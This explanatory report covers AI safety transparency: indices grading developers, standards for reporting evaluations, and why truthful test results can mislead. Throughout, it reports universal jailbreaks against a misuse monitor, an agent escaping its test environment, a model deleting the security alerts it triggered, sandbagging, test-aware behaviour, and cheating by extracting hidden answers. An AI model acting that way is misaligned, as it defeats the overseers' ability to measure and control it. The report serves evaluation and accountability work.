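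Most companies disclose something about their safety evaluations but are more secretive about training data, computing power and what happens once people use their models. Wan and colleagues found that even the evaluation disclosures often describe methods in too little detail for outsiders to reproduce the tests. Scores can also be inflated when test material appears in a model's training data, and no company adequately disclosed this train-test overlap. Developers can check for it by searching their training data for the test questions, but outsiders usually can't see that data.

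The transparency index does not measure safety. Many of its indicators cover topics such as pay for data suppliers and energy use, which are important but have little to do with whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, tries to grade safety more directly. For its summer 2026 edition, it gathered evidence on nine companies from public documents and a survey of the companies, up to 3 June. Seven experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the governance researcher Robert Trager, graded each company in six areas. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

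The table lists these grades beside the transparency index scores. In the 2025 index, the middle group averaged 36 out of 100 and the bottom group 15.

| Developer | Published framework | Wan and colleagues, 2025 | AI Safety Index, overall | AI Safety Index, information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Middle | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | Middle | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Middle (as Google) | C | B− |
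| Meta | Yes | Middle | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | No | Not scored | D− | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | Middle (as Alibaba) | D− | D |
| xAI | Yes | Bottom | F | D |
| DeepSeek | No | Middle | F | D− |
| Mistral | No | Bottom | F | D− |

DeepSeek's rating depended heavily on what researchers asked. It was in the same group as Anthropic and OpenAI when Wan and colleagues asked how companies build and distribute their models, but it failed when the institute's experts looked for dangerous-capability tests, a framework and a plan for severe risks.

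Ten of the 37 indicators in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index fall under information sharing. They include openness about a model's instructions and intended behaviour, reports of serious incidents, and participation in voluntary schemes. Companies earn credit on one indicator for answering the institute's own survey, and on another for endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. A company could reasonably decline to endorse the statement and still run its models safely.

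Each of the top three companies got its best grade in information sharing, but that grade does not determine the ranking. Averaging the other five grades leaves the companies in the same order, except for Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which are too close to separate by letter grades.

But disclosure also affects those other five grades. Reviewers know about a company's risk assessments mainly from what it has published or told them. Four indicators concern the quality of the safety framework, and a company that hasn't published one can hardly satisfy them. Only four of the 37 indicators are benchmarks, which measure how models behave. A developer that tested carefully but published nothing would therefore score very badly.

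The five companies that answered the survey also took the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, or their answers may have given reviewers more good practice to reward. The grades alone can't separate these explanations. It seems fair to read the index as a grade for the safety work a company can show, which can differ from the safety of its models.

The institute grades companies on more than how much they publish. Several leading developers expanded their frameworks before the index came out, but reviewers still criticised them for vague thresholds, a lack of truly independent audits and unclear authority. For example, reviewers could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a release without executives' agreement. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C between the winter and summer editions, while Meta's rose from D to D+. The institute kept 35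 indicators from the earlier edition and added two, on safety incidents and military use, so its grades are easier to compare over time than the transparency index's scores.

### What a useful test report would contain

An index covers a whole company, so it can't go into much detail on any single test. STREAM (A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports), which McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, focuses on individual tests. Its first version has 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological risks, and developers can use them as a checklist. For most criteria, a developer earns partial credit for a minimum of information and full credit for a complete account.

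Reed and colleagues applied the STREAM standard to three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reports came out before the standard did, so they show what developers chose to include without it. Two researchers normally assessed each test separately, then all three met to settle disagreements, occasionally by a vote. They sent their assessments to the companies for comment. The process still involved judgement, and all three researchers had helped to write STREAM.

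| Part of the report | What a developer should include under STREAM | What Reed and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | The danger a test relates to, the results that would confirm or rule out concern, and a sample question with an answer | No report had a sample question |
| Construction and scoring | The number and type of questions, how graders scored the answers, and how far the graders agreed | OpenAI explained clearly how it had changed one test, ProtocolQA, but not what its easier format meant for results on another |
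| Elicitation | The exact model version, any active safeguards, and the techniques for getting the best performance | No report had full details of the techniques |
| Performance | Typical scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions | On the Virology Capabilities Test, only Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals |
| Comparison | How well people do on the test and who they were, or another suitable comparison | On the same test, only Google DeepMind left out human scores |
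| Interpretation | An overall conclusion, what would prove it wrong, the time staff had to interpret the results, and any notable disagreements | No report stated concretely what would prove its conclusions wrong |

No developer met more than about half of the applicable criteria for any single test, even counting partial credit. OpenAI met 11 of 20 for ProtocolQA, which covers errors in laboratory procedures, and 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological risk. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

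Combining the best practices from all three reports would satisfy 16 of the 23 criteria at least partly, but only eight in full. The developers could therefore improve considerably by copying one another, and Stelling and colleagues found much the same about safety frameworks. The other seven criteria would take more work because no developer had yet shown how to meet them.

Some omissions make it hard to tell how capable a model is. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models on six tests, which showed that it had improved but not whether it had reached expert level. Reed and colleagues found human scores for the same tests and added them to the chart. Gemini beat the experts on three and was plausibly within the margin of error on the rest. The comparison is imperfect because the experts took the virology test in a harder format than the model did. Still, most readers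 would be more worried to learn that a model is about as good as an expert, or better, than that it is somewhat better than the last version.

Anthropic's report had a different gap. One of its tests had 33 private questions about biological weapons and how to make them. Readers could not tell whether the questions required the model to recall facts or plan a project, and a high score would mean much more if they required planning. Developers have good reason to keep such questions private, because publishing them could help an attacker or put the answers into later models' training data. Publishing one sample question with the dangerous parts removed would avoid most of this risk and tell readers a great deal about the other questions.

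The missing details on elicitation are probably more serious, because they affect every low score. Suppose a developer reports that a model solved 20% of the problems in a test. If its staff spent weeks improving the prompts and gave the model suitable tools, the result is fairly reassuring. If they asked each question once with a standard prompt, someone more determined might get much better results from the model. An outsider can't tell which happened unless the report describes the methods.

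A developer that doesn't state what would prove its conclusion wrong can also interpret almost any result as acceptable. It could instead commit to a rule before testing, such as treating a model as dangerous if it beats the median expert on three out of four tests. Outsiders could then check whether the developer followed the rule, even if they disagreed with it. This was still a problem in late 2026. When Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the company's higher weapons threshold, Zvi Mowshowitz still had to ask what result would have changed that decision.

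Reporting has improved in other respects. OpenAI's May 2026 card for GPT-5.5 Instant gives a human baseline for each of its four biology tests. But that is only one card, and nobody appears to have repeated the full comparison on the 2026 cards.

Reed and colleagues chose the three reports partly because they were among the most detailed of their time. Some other developers had published no report on their flagship model, or too little about chemical and biological tests for a useful comparison. Reporting across the industry was therefore usually worse than these results suggest.

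The first version of STREAM also leaves out some of the most important evidence, because it does not apply to red teaming or to studies of how much a model helps people with a task. Anthropic relied heavily on a study of the second kind for Mythos 5.2. A developer could also meet every criterion with a poor test if it described the test well, though readers would at least be able to see that the test was poor.

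### Audit cards

STREAM mostly covers the test itself, but a reader may also want to know who ran it and under what conditions. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short document to accompany an evaluation and supply this context. It would cover who the evaluators are, what they set out to examine, how they did it, what access and resources they had, what protected the integrity of the process, and how others can review the findings.

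METR was unpaid and had only ten business days to test Claude Opus 5.5. Its work was therefore more independent than a company's own testing, but it could easily miss a problem that takes a month to find. An audit card would state both facts beside the result.

Information about whether and how an evaluation was reviewed matters most if the evaluators are wrong. Another expert might need to see the raw results, repeat part of the test or challenge the conclusion, and readers should know whether anyone was able to do so.

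Staufer and colleagues found that most of the evaluation reports they examined omitted important context, such as the evaluators' backgrounds, conflicts of interest, and level of access to the model. A developer could supply most of this with little effort and without revealing anything dangerous. For internal tests, it could also state whether the staff who ran them reported to the managers responsible for launching the model, and whether anyone outside that team had checked the results.

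## How can outsiders use what is published?

Researchers, watchdogs, officials, customers, journalists and a developer's own employees use safety frameworks and system cards mostly to compare what the developer promised with what it reports. Readers can find contradictions and missing evidence this way without access to the model. The comparison can't prove that a model is safe, and there is little clear evidence that outside criticism has changed what developers do.

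### Who uses the documents

Researchers use system cards to repeat or criticise a developer's tests. SecureBio, for example, retested OpenAI's o3 using a different format. Reed and colleagues note that the questions also differed slightly, because OpenAI had used an early version of the test.

Watchdogs and journalists look for broken promises. When OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, Fortune (2026) compared the launch with the company's promise not to release a model rated "High" for risk without safeguards. Within a week, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of leaving out one of the promised safeguards.

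Governments and people who defend computer systems can use the documents as a warning. In its November 2025 card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI wrote that it expected its models to cross the High threshold for cybersecurity "in the near future". About three months later, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as having crossed it. In August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out the higher "Critical" rating for Astra, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It confirmed that rating about three weeks later. Three weeks is enough time to install overdue security updates but not to replace old systems. There is no public record of how many organisations did either.

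Officials also rely on journalists, especially after an incident. In an August 2026 letter to OpenAI, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and attorneys general from other states said the company had failed to confirm that its testing environment was isolated before one of its agents escaped and reached the internet. They cited reports by Reuters and Tom's Hardware.

A company deciding whether to use a model needs to know when the safeguards will interfere with its work. A security firm reading the GPT-5.3-Codex card would learn that OpenAI's monitor caught 88.8% of the responses it should have flagged in a deliberately difficult test. But only 24.1% of the responses it flagged were high-risk or harmful, so it raised about three false alarms for every correct one. *Cyber Safety*, a page for software developers, adds that OpenAI sends high-risk requests to the less capable GPT-5.2. The firm might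 therefore apply for OpenAI's trusted-access programme before relying on the model.

Employees can cite a published framework when they think their managers are ignoring it. OpenAI lets staff report suspected violations and request a summary of a model's test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. No public case seems to exist of an employee using these rights to change a release, but such disputes would normally stay private.

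### A procedure for checking a release

A careful reader can check a release in six steps.

1. **List what the framework promises** for a model with the rating the developer has given it. Include promises about what the developer will publish, and save the version in force.
2. **Find each item in the card.** Note whether the developer gives a test result, a description or only an assurance.
3. **Compare the card with the previous one.** Look for lower scores, missing tests and changed definitions.
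4. **Look for outside results on the same model.** Check which version the outsiders tested and which safeguards were active.
5. **Record what is absent.** A developer may have done something without reporting it, so "not reported" is a safer note than "not done".
6. **Ask the developer about the gaps.** A narrow question, such as what score a model got on a named test, is harder to answer with a general statement.

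### The procedure applied to GPT-5.3-Codex

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold but could not rule it out. The framework in force, dated April 2025, lists four requirements for a model rated High.

| Requirement at High | What OpenAI reports in the card | What remains unclear |
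|---|---|---|
| Strong security during development | Access controls, monitoring and dedicated security teams, all in general terms | How well they work. The passage refers to the weights of ChatGPT agent, an older product |
| Safeguards against misuse before public release | Training to refuse, automated monitors, action against accounts, identity checks, and the results of attacks on the monitor | How often all the safeguards would fail together |
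| Safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use | Monitoring that reviews the model's actions only afterwards | Whether OpenAI had to meet this requirement at all |
| Contributions to cyberdefence | A free security tool for some open-source projects, and special access for vetted defenders | How much these measures help |

The evidence on misuse is detailed and fairly unflattering. Red-teamers spent 1,375 hours attacking the monitor while it was protecting earlier models, looking for universal jailbreaks, which get past a safeguard on a range of forbidden requests. They found six complete ones, or about one every 229 hours. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, developed a universal jailbreak in only about ten hours. It worked on 77.8% of the test requests when testers could make up to 200 attempts at each.

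OpenAI judged the remaining risk acceptable, partly because it expected new jailbreaks to be hard to discover. The AISI result makes it doubtful that they are hard for experts to discover. OpenAI's other main reason, that it monitors accounts, is stronger, because someone who tries a forbidden request 200 times ought to attract attention.

For the third step, the most useful comparison comes from OpenAI's cyber range, where GPT-5.2-Codex passed 8 of the 15 scenarios and GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12. Readers who check the details will also find that OpenAI's text describes GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as solving the "Leaked Token" scenario, while its table marks that as a failure. The model's total of 60% matches the nine passes in the table, so the mistake is probably in the text. The error does not affect the High rating.

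Tests by Irregular, an outside security company, gave a more mixed picture of GPT-5.3-Codex's progress. The model succeeded in 86% of runs on simulated network attacks, up from 68% for GPT-5.2-Codex, but scored 72% on finding and exploiting software flaws, slightly below the older model's 75%. It solved none of Irregular's longer scenarios, which require planning over many stages.

The largest gap is in the evidence on long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long operation without human direction. OpenAI concedes that it has no robust test for this and relies on substitutes. It names one, TerminalBench, but does not report the model's score or say what score would have raised concern.

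### The dispute over misalignment safeguards

The Midas Project focused on the third requirement in the table. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the group accused OpenAI of releasing a High model without the promised safeguards against misalignment. The group argued that this broke a California law requiring large developers to follow their own frameworks. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the safeguards were necessary only for models that also had long-range autonomy, which it said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown.

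OpenAI writes in its card that its internal monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards for internal use, because the monitoring does not stop harm as it happens. OpenAI's defence therefore depends mainly on whether the requirement applied, which narrows the dispute.

The framework's wording partly supports both sides. In its list of safeguards for High cybersecurity capability, OpenAI calls for protection against misalignment in "large-scale internal deployment" and does not mention autonomy. In the next column, which explains the danger, OpenAI writes that a model could escape its controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. OpenAI maintains that it meant this condition to apply to the safeguards too. OpenAI also proposes in the framework a misalignment report for any High model with long-range autonomy, which would be redundant for cybersecurity if every High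 model already needed one.

But OpenAI lists "lack of autonomous capability" among the arguments it can use to show that its safeguards against misalignment are sufficient. This suggests that a model's low autonomy was one way to meet the requirement and did not exempt OpenAI from it. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, wrote that the rule "doesn't look ambiguous" to him. The Midas Project's reading is more natural, but OpenAI's is possible.

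OpenAI wrote in the card that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, had already called the framework unclear about whether autonomy would trigger these safeguards. This supports OpenAI's claim that the ambiguity was genuine. It also means the warning had been public for ten months, and OpenAI could have settled the question before it had a model to release.

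Even OpenAI's reading depended on the model lacking long-range autonomy. The Midas Project doubted that OpenAI could be sure of this, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Some of the evidence in the card supports this doubt. OpenAI writes that the cyber range results suggest "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one scenario, the model found a key in a log file and used it to delete the security alerts it had triggered. CAISI saw the model make new discoveries after tens of hours of analysis.

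GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of Irregular's longest scenarios, which is evidence that it lacked the autonomy in question. The card also quotes a warning from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, that the model's greater skill at sabotage may weaken safety arguments based on what a model cannot do. Apollo used short tasks and told the model to commit sabotage, so its results are weak evidence about long operations. Overall, the evidence does not establish that the model had this autonomy, but it gives OpenAI weak grounds for ruling it out.

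The California Attorney General's office told Fortune that it could not confirm or deny an investigation, and no public decision seems to have followed. The only documented correction was by Fortune, which changed its story's headline to make clear that OpenAI disputed the allegation.

The Midas Project would have had little to complain about without the framework and the card. The complaint would also have been harder to make if OpenAI had left out its candid remarks on monitoring and ambiguous wording.

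### What Simula could check

Simula, a Norwegian research institute, examined a much longer document. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with others from OpenAI and Google. The researchers did not test the models. When Simula published its summary, nobody outside Anthropic could have tested them, because the company had shut both down for all users to comply with an emergency US export control order.

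Simula's researchers could check how Anthropic's reporting had changed and whether its summaries matched its results. They found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about test material in its training data, and they thought it had played down several declines in safety. UK AISI had found Mythos 5 about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks, meaning it worked against attempts to test it. The model had also become worse at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, and at handling conversations about self-harm.

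Anthropic reported all of these declines, but Simula objects that it gave them little prominence under a reassuring headline. That objection is partly a judgement about tone. The "seven times" figure would be more informative with the underlying rates, because a rise from 0.1% to 0.7% is much less alarming than one from 10% to 70%.

Simula could not verify several of Anthropic's best benchmark results because they depended on internal testing software, private methods, large computing budgets or settings that the public version of the model did not offer. OpenAI's and Google's cards had similar gaps, and Simula found that Anthropic disclosed more than either company about test material in training data and about how its models compared with competitors'.

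Another criticism, from Simula, is that Anthropic reduced the model's performance on advanced tasks without explicitly telling users. Anthropic describes this safeguard more narrowly in a passage of the card that a reader posted on the discussion site Hacker News. It says the limit applies to requests for help with building frontier language models, such as designing the systems that train them, and "will not be visible to the user". Anthropic therefore disclosed the practice to anyone who read the card, but a customer who hadn't read it might blame poor results on the model or on their own instructions. The reader posted the passage within an hour of the card's appearance on the site, so a long document can inform people quickly if one of them finds the relevant passage.

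### What outside scrutiny has changed

Developers have corrected cards, added tests and published late reports, but they seldom explain what prompted these steps. In April 2026, a day after publishing its card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic removed a quotation that had come from a different model. It also corrected its account of findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside group, to match the latest version of the group's report. Eleos may have asked for that change, or Anthropic may have noticed the problem itself.

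Google eventually published the missing safety results for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Transformer notes that for weeks it had been unclear whether the company had tested the model at all. Criticism may have led Google to publish sooner, but the company might have published then anyway.

The best-documented case of added tests began inside OpenAI. The company's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how it gave some staff a model designed for long tasks. The model failed in ways that existing tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from the failures.

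The Midas Project's complaint also had no clear effect. OpenAI had promised in the card to clarify its framework, but Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* does not list the complaint among the company's reasons for the August rewrite. By November, OpenAI was monitoring all internal deployments in which its models used tools, close to what critics had wanted in February, but it presented this as a lesson from the Hugging Face break-in. After the break-in, Fortune (2026) had again reported doubts about whether OpenAI had the required safeguards against misalignment.

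The documented changes came mostly from things the companies discovered or suffered themselves. Outside pressure could still have influenced any of these decisions without a company acknowledging it. Developers may also write more careful cards because they expect criticism, which would leave no visible correction, but both of these effects are guesses.

### The limits of outside checking

Few people have time to read the documents properly. At two minutes a page, Anthropic's 319-page card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would take more than ten hours. A regular reviewer of these cards admits in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* to skipping parts of it. The review of the next version, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, concentrates on what changed, which is a sensible way to save time but can carry an old mistake forward.

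Skill matters even more when outsiders test a model themselves. OpenAI observed that its more skilled groups of red-teamers found universal jailbreaks faster, while less skilled groups spent longer and found none. So an amateur who fails to break a safeguard has learned little about whether an expert could.

Limited computing power is another obstacle. CAISI was still getting new results from GPT-5.3-Codex after the model had processed at least 50 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. A university group that can pay for only a small fraction of that many tokens might wrongly conclude that the model had reached its limit.

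Even an outsider with time, skill and money may underestimate a model's abilities because of restrictions its developer has placed on it. Someone who measures GPT-5.3-Codex's hacking ability through the public product may get some answers from GPT-5.2, because OpenAI reroutes risky requests. Someone who tests how well Fable 5 can help to build language models will run into Anthropic's hidden limit on such help. OpenAI and Anthropic can remove these restrictions for testers they choose, as OpenAI did when it let Irregular test GPT-5.3-Codex, but the outsider then needs the developer's permission.

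## Why can a complete and honest report still mislead?

A developer with the time, money and permission to test a model properly, which outsiders often lack, can publish everything it found and still give readers the wrong impression. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends reading safety evaluations as scientists read one another's experiments, by asking what the researchers measured and what claims that supports. A developer can report truthfully what it measured but be mistaken about the claims its measurements support. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, similarly said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it was "very difficult" to make sure results are informative beyond the specific settings of a test.

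### Abilities that testers fail to find

A high score on a sound test shows that a model has an ability, but a low score shows only that the testers didn't bring it out. For example, refusals lowered the scores of Anthropic's September 2026 model on some biology tests. If Anthropic hadn't noticed this, it could have published those scores in good faith even though they understated the model's ability.

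Evaluators can also find more ability in a model by using more computing power, as CAISI did with GPT-5.3-Codex. A team that stopped much earlier would probably have described the model as weaker, and its report would still have been accurate about everything the team saw.

Testers can at least check whether extra effort still raises the score. If the score is still rising when they stop, it is only a lower limit on the model's ability. If doubling the tokens or attempts no longer changes the score, the result is more reassuring, though a better technique might still raise it. NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement and evaluation, includes such elicitation experiments in its guidance for outside evaluators.

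Extra effort can uncover bad behaviour too. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes giving AI "auditor agents" a lot of computing power to search for ways a model might misbehave. An auditor changes the task and adapts its next attempt to the model's response. These audits caught models using other people's credentials and inventing replacement records without telling the user. When an audit exposes a gap in OpenAI's fixed tests, the company builds a new test to fill it. An earlier report could have included every result and still missed the problem.

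A model might also deliberately underperform when tested. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic warns in its 2026 risk report that people could instruct a model to underperform on tests of dangerous abilities, or that a model could do so without being told to, perhaps to improve its chances of release. The evidence that models can do this is stronger than the evidence that they do it unprompted. OpenAI's Astra underperformed without the monitors noticing, but only after OpenAI had told it to hide from them.

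### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Suppose a model recognises 80% of its tests and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves in 5% of the rest. In 1,000 tests, it misbehaves in 10 of the 200 it doesn't recognise, so the developer reports a rate of 1%. If the model rarely mistakes real work for a test, its rate in use will be close to 5%.

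In general, the reported rate is (1 − *a*) × *m*, where *a* is the share of tests the model recognises and *m* is how often it misbehaves in the others. If the next model recognises 90% of its tests and *m* is still 5%, the developer will report 0.5%. The reported rate will have halved, even though the new model misbehaves just as often in tests it doesn't recognise.

The developer can't fully correct for this, because it mostly detects that a model has recognised a test when the model says so in writing. Suppose the first model did this in only half the cases where it recognised a test. The developer could exclude those 400 cases, but it would then find 10 failures in the remaining 600, or about 1.7%, which is still a third of the true rate.

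Awareness can grow quickly during training. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that it rose from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental training run. If *m* stayed at 5%, that rise alone would cut the reported rate from 4.9% to about 4%.

More recent models recognise tests much more often, but the effect on their behaviour is less simple than in the example. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in an OpenAI safety test with comparable decisions in real use, taken from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The test measures whether an agent respects warnings it comes across during a long task. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the models mentioned being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to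 23.5% of real ones.

All six models nevertheless behaved worse in the test than in real use, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. How a model interpreted the test's purpose seems to explain much of the gap. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly identified it as a test of respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they misidentified it as a test of resisting prompt injection. This makes sense, because a model that mistakes a warning for an instruction planted by an attacker has a reason to ignore it.

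Hsu and Arnesen also tested this explanation with an experiment. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct objective raised its score substantially and telling it a wrong one lowered the score. The test and real cases were only roughly matched, and six models are too few for a firm conclusion, but the study shows that awareness can make a model look worse as well as better. OpenAI adds that models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use. The test was therefore somewhat useful for ranking models, even though it gave the wrong rate.

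A small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2 found an effect in the more worrying direction. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) used a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat and added one line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The line indicated both that the task was a test and what the benchmark measured, so the result is compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's. The experiment covered one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the result very tentative. Fable 5.2 still cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws.

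Developers can try to suppress a model's awareness of being tested, with mixed results. Anthropic tried this on Claude Opus 4.6 with steering, which alters a model's internal activity. Mowshowitz explains in *Claude Opus 4.6* that steering made the model mention being tested less often but had little effect on awareness it didn't express. The results suggested that the model might be more willing to help with harmful requests in realistic conditions than in tests. But suspecting a test may be part of how the model spots misuse, in which case it might be equally careful with real users.

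Awareness also makes a very clean report harder to interpret. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and hid misbehaviour in fairly obvious ways, because OpenAI had caught and reported these faults. If later models show far fewer faults, METR may become more concerned, since training could have taught the models to avoid detection.

### What refusal rates and single questions miss

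Even if a model recognises none of its tests, the tests may measure the wrong behaviour. In *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026), Anthropic explains that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on tests that somebody built. "A safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it," the company writes. It defines a safety evaluation as a measure of whether a model's response makes harm more or less likely, and how severe that harm would be.

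Refusal rates are a poor substitute for that, because a model that refuses every question about suicide turns away people who need support. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan quotes Anthropic's view that declining to engage with a user in crisis "is, itself, a failure".

*RefusalBench*, a test of how models respond to questions about biology, shows why a single refusal rate can mislead. Nine models refused at least 95% of clearly dangerous requests, so they would look about equally safe in a report that gave only that figure. But their refusal rates for harmless requests ranged from 3% to 91%. In 2023, Anthropic described a related mistake of its own. Some of its models had scored a perfect 0 on a test of social bias, but they weren't answering the questions. Staff were optimistic about the result until a colleague who had helped develop the test asked whether the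 models were answering at all.

Single-prompt tests have a different weakness, because people often get harmful information from a model gradually. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes Anthropic's example of a user who presents a romance scam as an attempt to find a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question may look innocent, but the whole conversation can reveal a plan to target vulnerable people.

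Anthropic recommends using a second AI model to play the user and respond to each answer. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate response at any point. Scoring whole conversations this way can change the headline result considerably. If a model has an independent 1% chance of a bad answer at each turn, it will give at least one in about 10% of ten-turn conversations. A user who deliberately escalates would probably get a bad answer more often.

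There are too many of the longer conversations for people to read, so developers use AI models as graders. Anthropic warns that these graders may miss harmful information, or give higher scores to longer answers or to models from the same company as the grader. A grader might mark an answer as safe because it includes a warning, even though dangerous instructions follow. If 4% of answers are harmful and the grader misses half of them without raising any false alarms, the developer will honestly report 2%. Anthropic's remedy is to compare the grader's decisions with those of human experts and publish the uncertainty in the scores.

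### Leaked questions and easy tests

Train-test overlap can make a model look better than it is. Suppose 30 of a test's 100 questions appear in the training data. A model that has memorized those 30 answers and can solve 40% of the other 70 questions will score 58%, but 40% is a better estimate of how it would do on new questions.

How much harm the error does depends on the test. If the questions measure skills needed to make a weapon, overlap with the training data exaggerates the danger, and the developer may add safeguards it did not need. If they measure whether the model refuses dangerous requests, overlap exaggerates its safety, because the model may have learned to refuse those particular requests and still comply with differently worded ones. Anthropic recommends new and varied questions to reduce the problem, but changing the questions makes scores harder to compare from year to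 year.

A test also becomes less informative as models get close to full marks. If one model scores 99% on a test of laboratory skills and the next scores 100%, the second could be slightly better or much better. The developer can no longer use the test to show that a model is below a dangerous threshold, so it has to rely on weaker evidence, such as the impressions Anthropic used to judge Claude Opus 5's autonomy.

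Fixed tests of behaviour can similarly become less useful over time. OpenAI observes that better models notice inconsistencies in simulated tools and synthetic data, so a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next. Models can recognise even simulations based on real conversations from such inconsistencies.

### Testing one version and releasing another

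A developer often tests a model while still improving it. In an early example, OpenAI disclosed in its December 2024 system card for o1 that it ran dangerous-capability tests and outside red-teaming on a near-final version, then made further changes before release. OpenAI judged that the results still applied because the changes were small. That was probably true, but readers had to rely on OpenAI's judgment.

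The product may also combine several models. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic's apps automatically sent some prompts for Claude Fable 5 to the older Opus 4.8, including prompts that filters had flagged as being about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. The coding tool Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log, not in the answer. An evaluator who didn't search the logs could have published Opus 4.8's answers as evidence about Fable 5. Developers who connected directly to the model got a refusal instead, so two careful teams testing "Fable 5" could have got different results.

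Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who studies AI evaluation, told NPR that results vary more as testers move from a model to a system built around it, and then to several systems acting together. A reader therefore needs to know which version was tested and with which safeguards.

### How a scoring rule changes the result

Even when everyone agrees on the model and the data, the result can depend on how the tester scores the data. In METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the effect was large. METR estimates a "50% time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that METR used over 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a full day.

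Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
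|---|---|---|
| Counted it as failure, the usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out the attempts that involved cheating | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Each method is reasonable, but each has a drawback. Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the question is whether the model can do the job as asked, but a model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model's ingenuity, even though finding an answer key is different from doing the work. Leaving out the cheating avoids both assumptions, but it removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, which is why the middle estimate has an upper limit of more than five years of full-time work.

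The choice would change a headline. At 11.3 hours, Sol was roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6. At 270 hours, it could supposedly complete nearly seven weeks of full-time work, far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. METR published all three figures and described none as a robust measurement. It based its conclusion that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

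METR's openness let readers see the problem. If it had followed its standard method and reported only 11.3 hours, the report could have been entirely true, but readers would not have known how much that figure depended on the rule.

### The pull of a good result

A tester who didn't care about the outcome could make all these errors. Developers do care, because a good result lets them release a model sooner and with fewer restrictions. Wanting a good result could affect which tests they choose, how long they spend on them and how they interpret the results.

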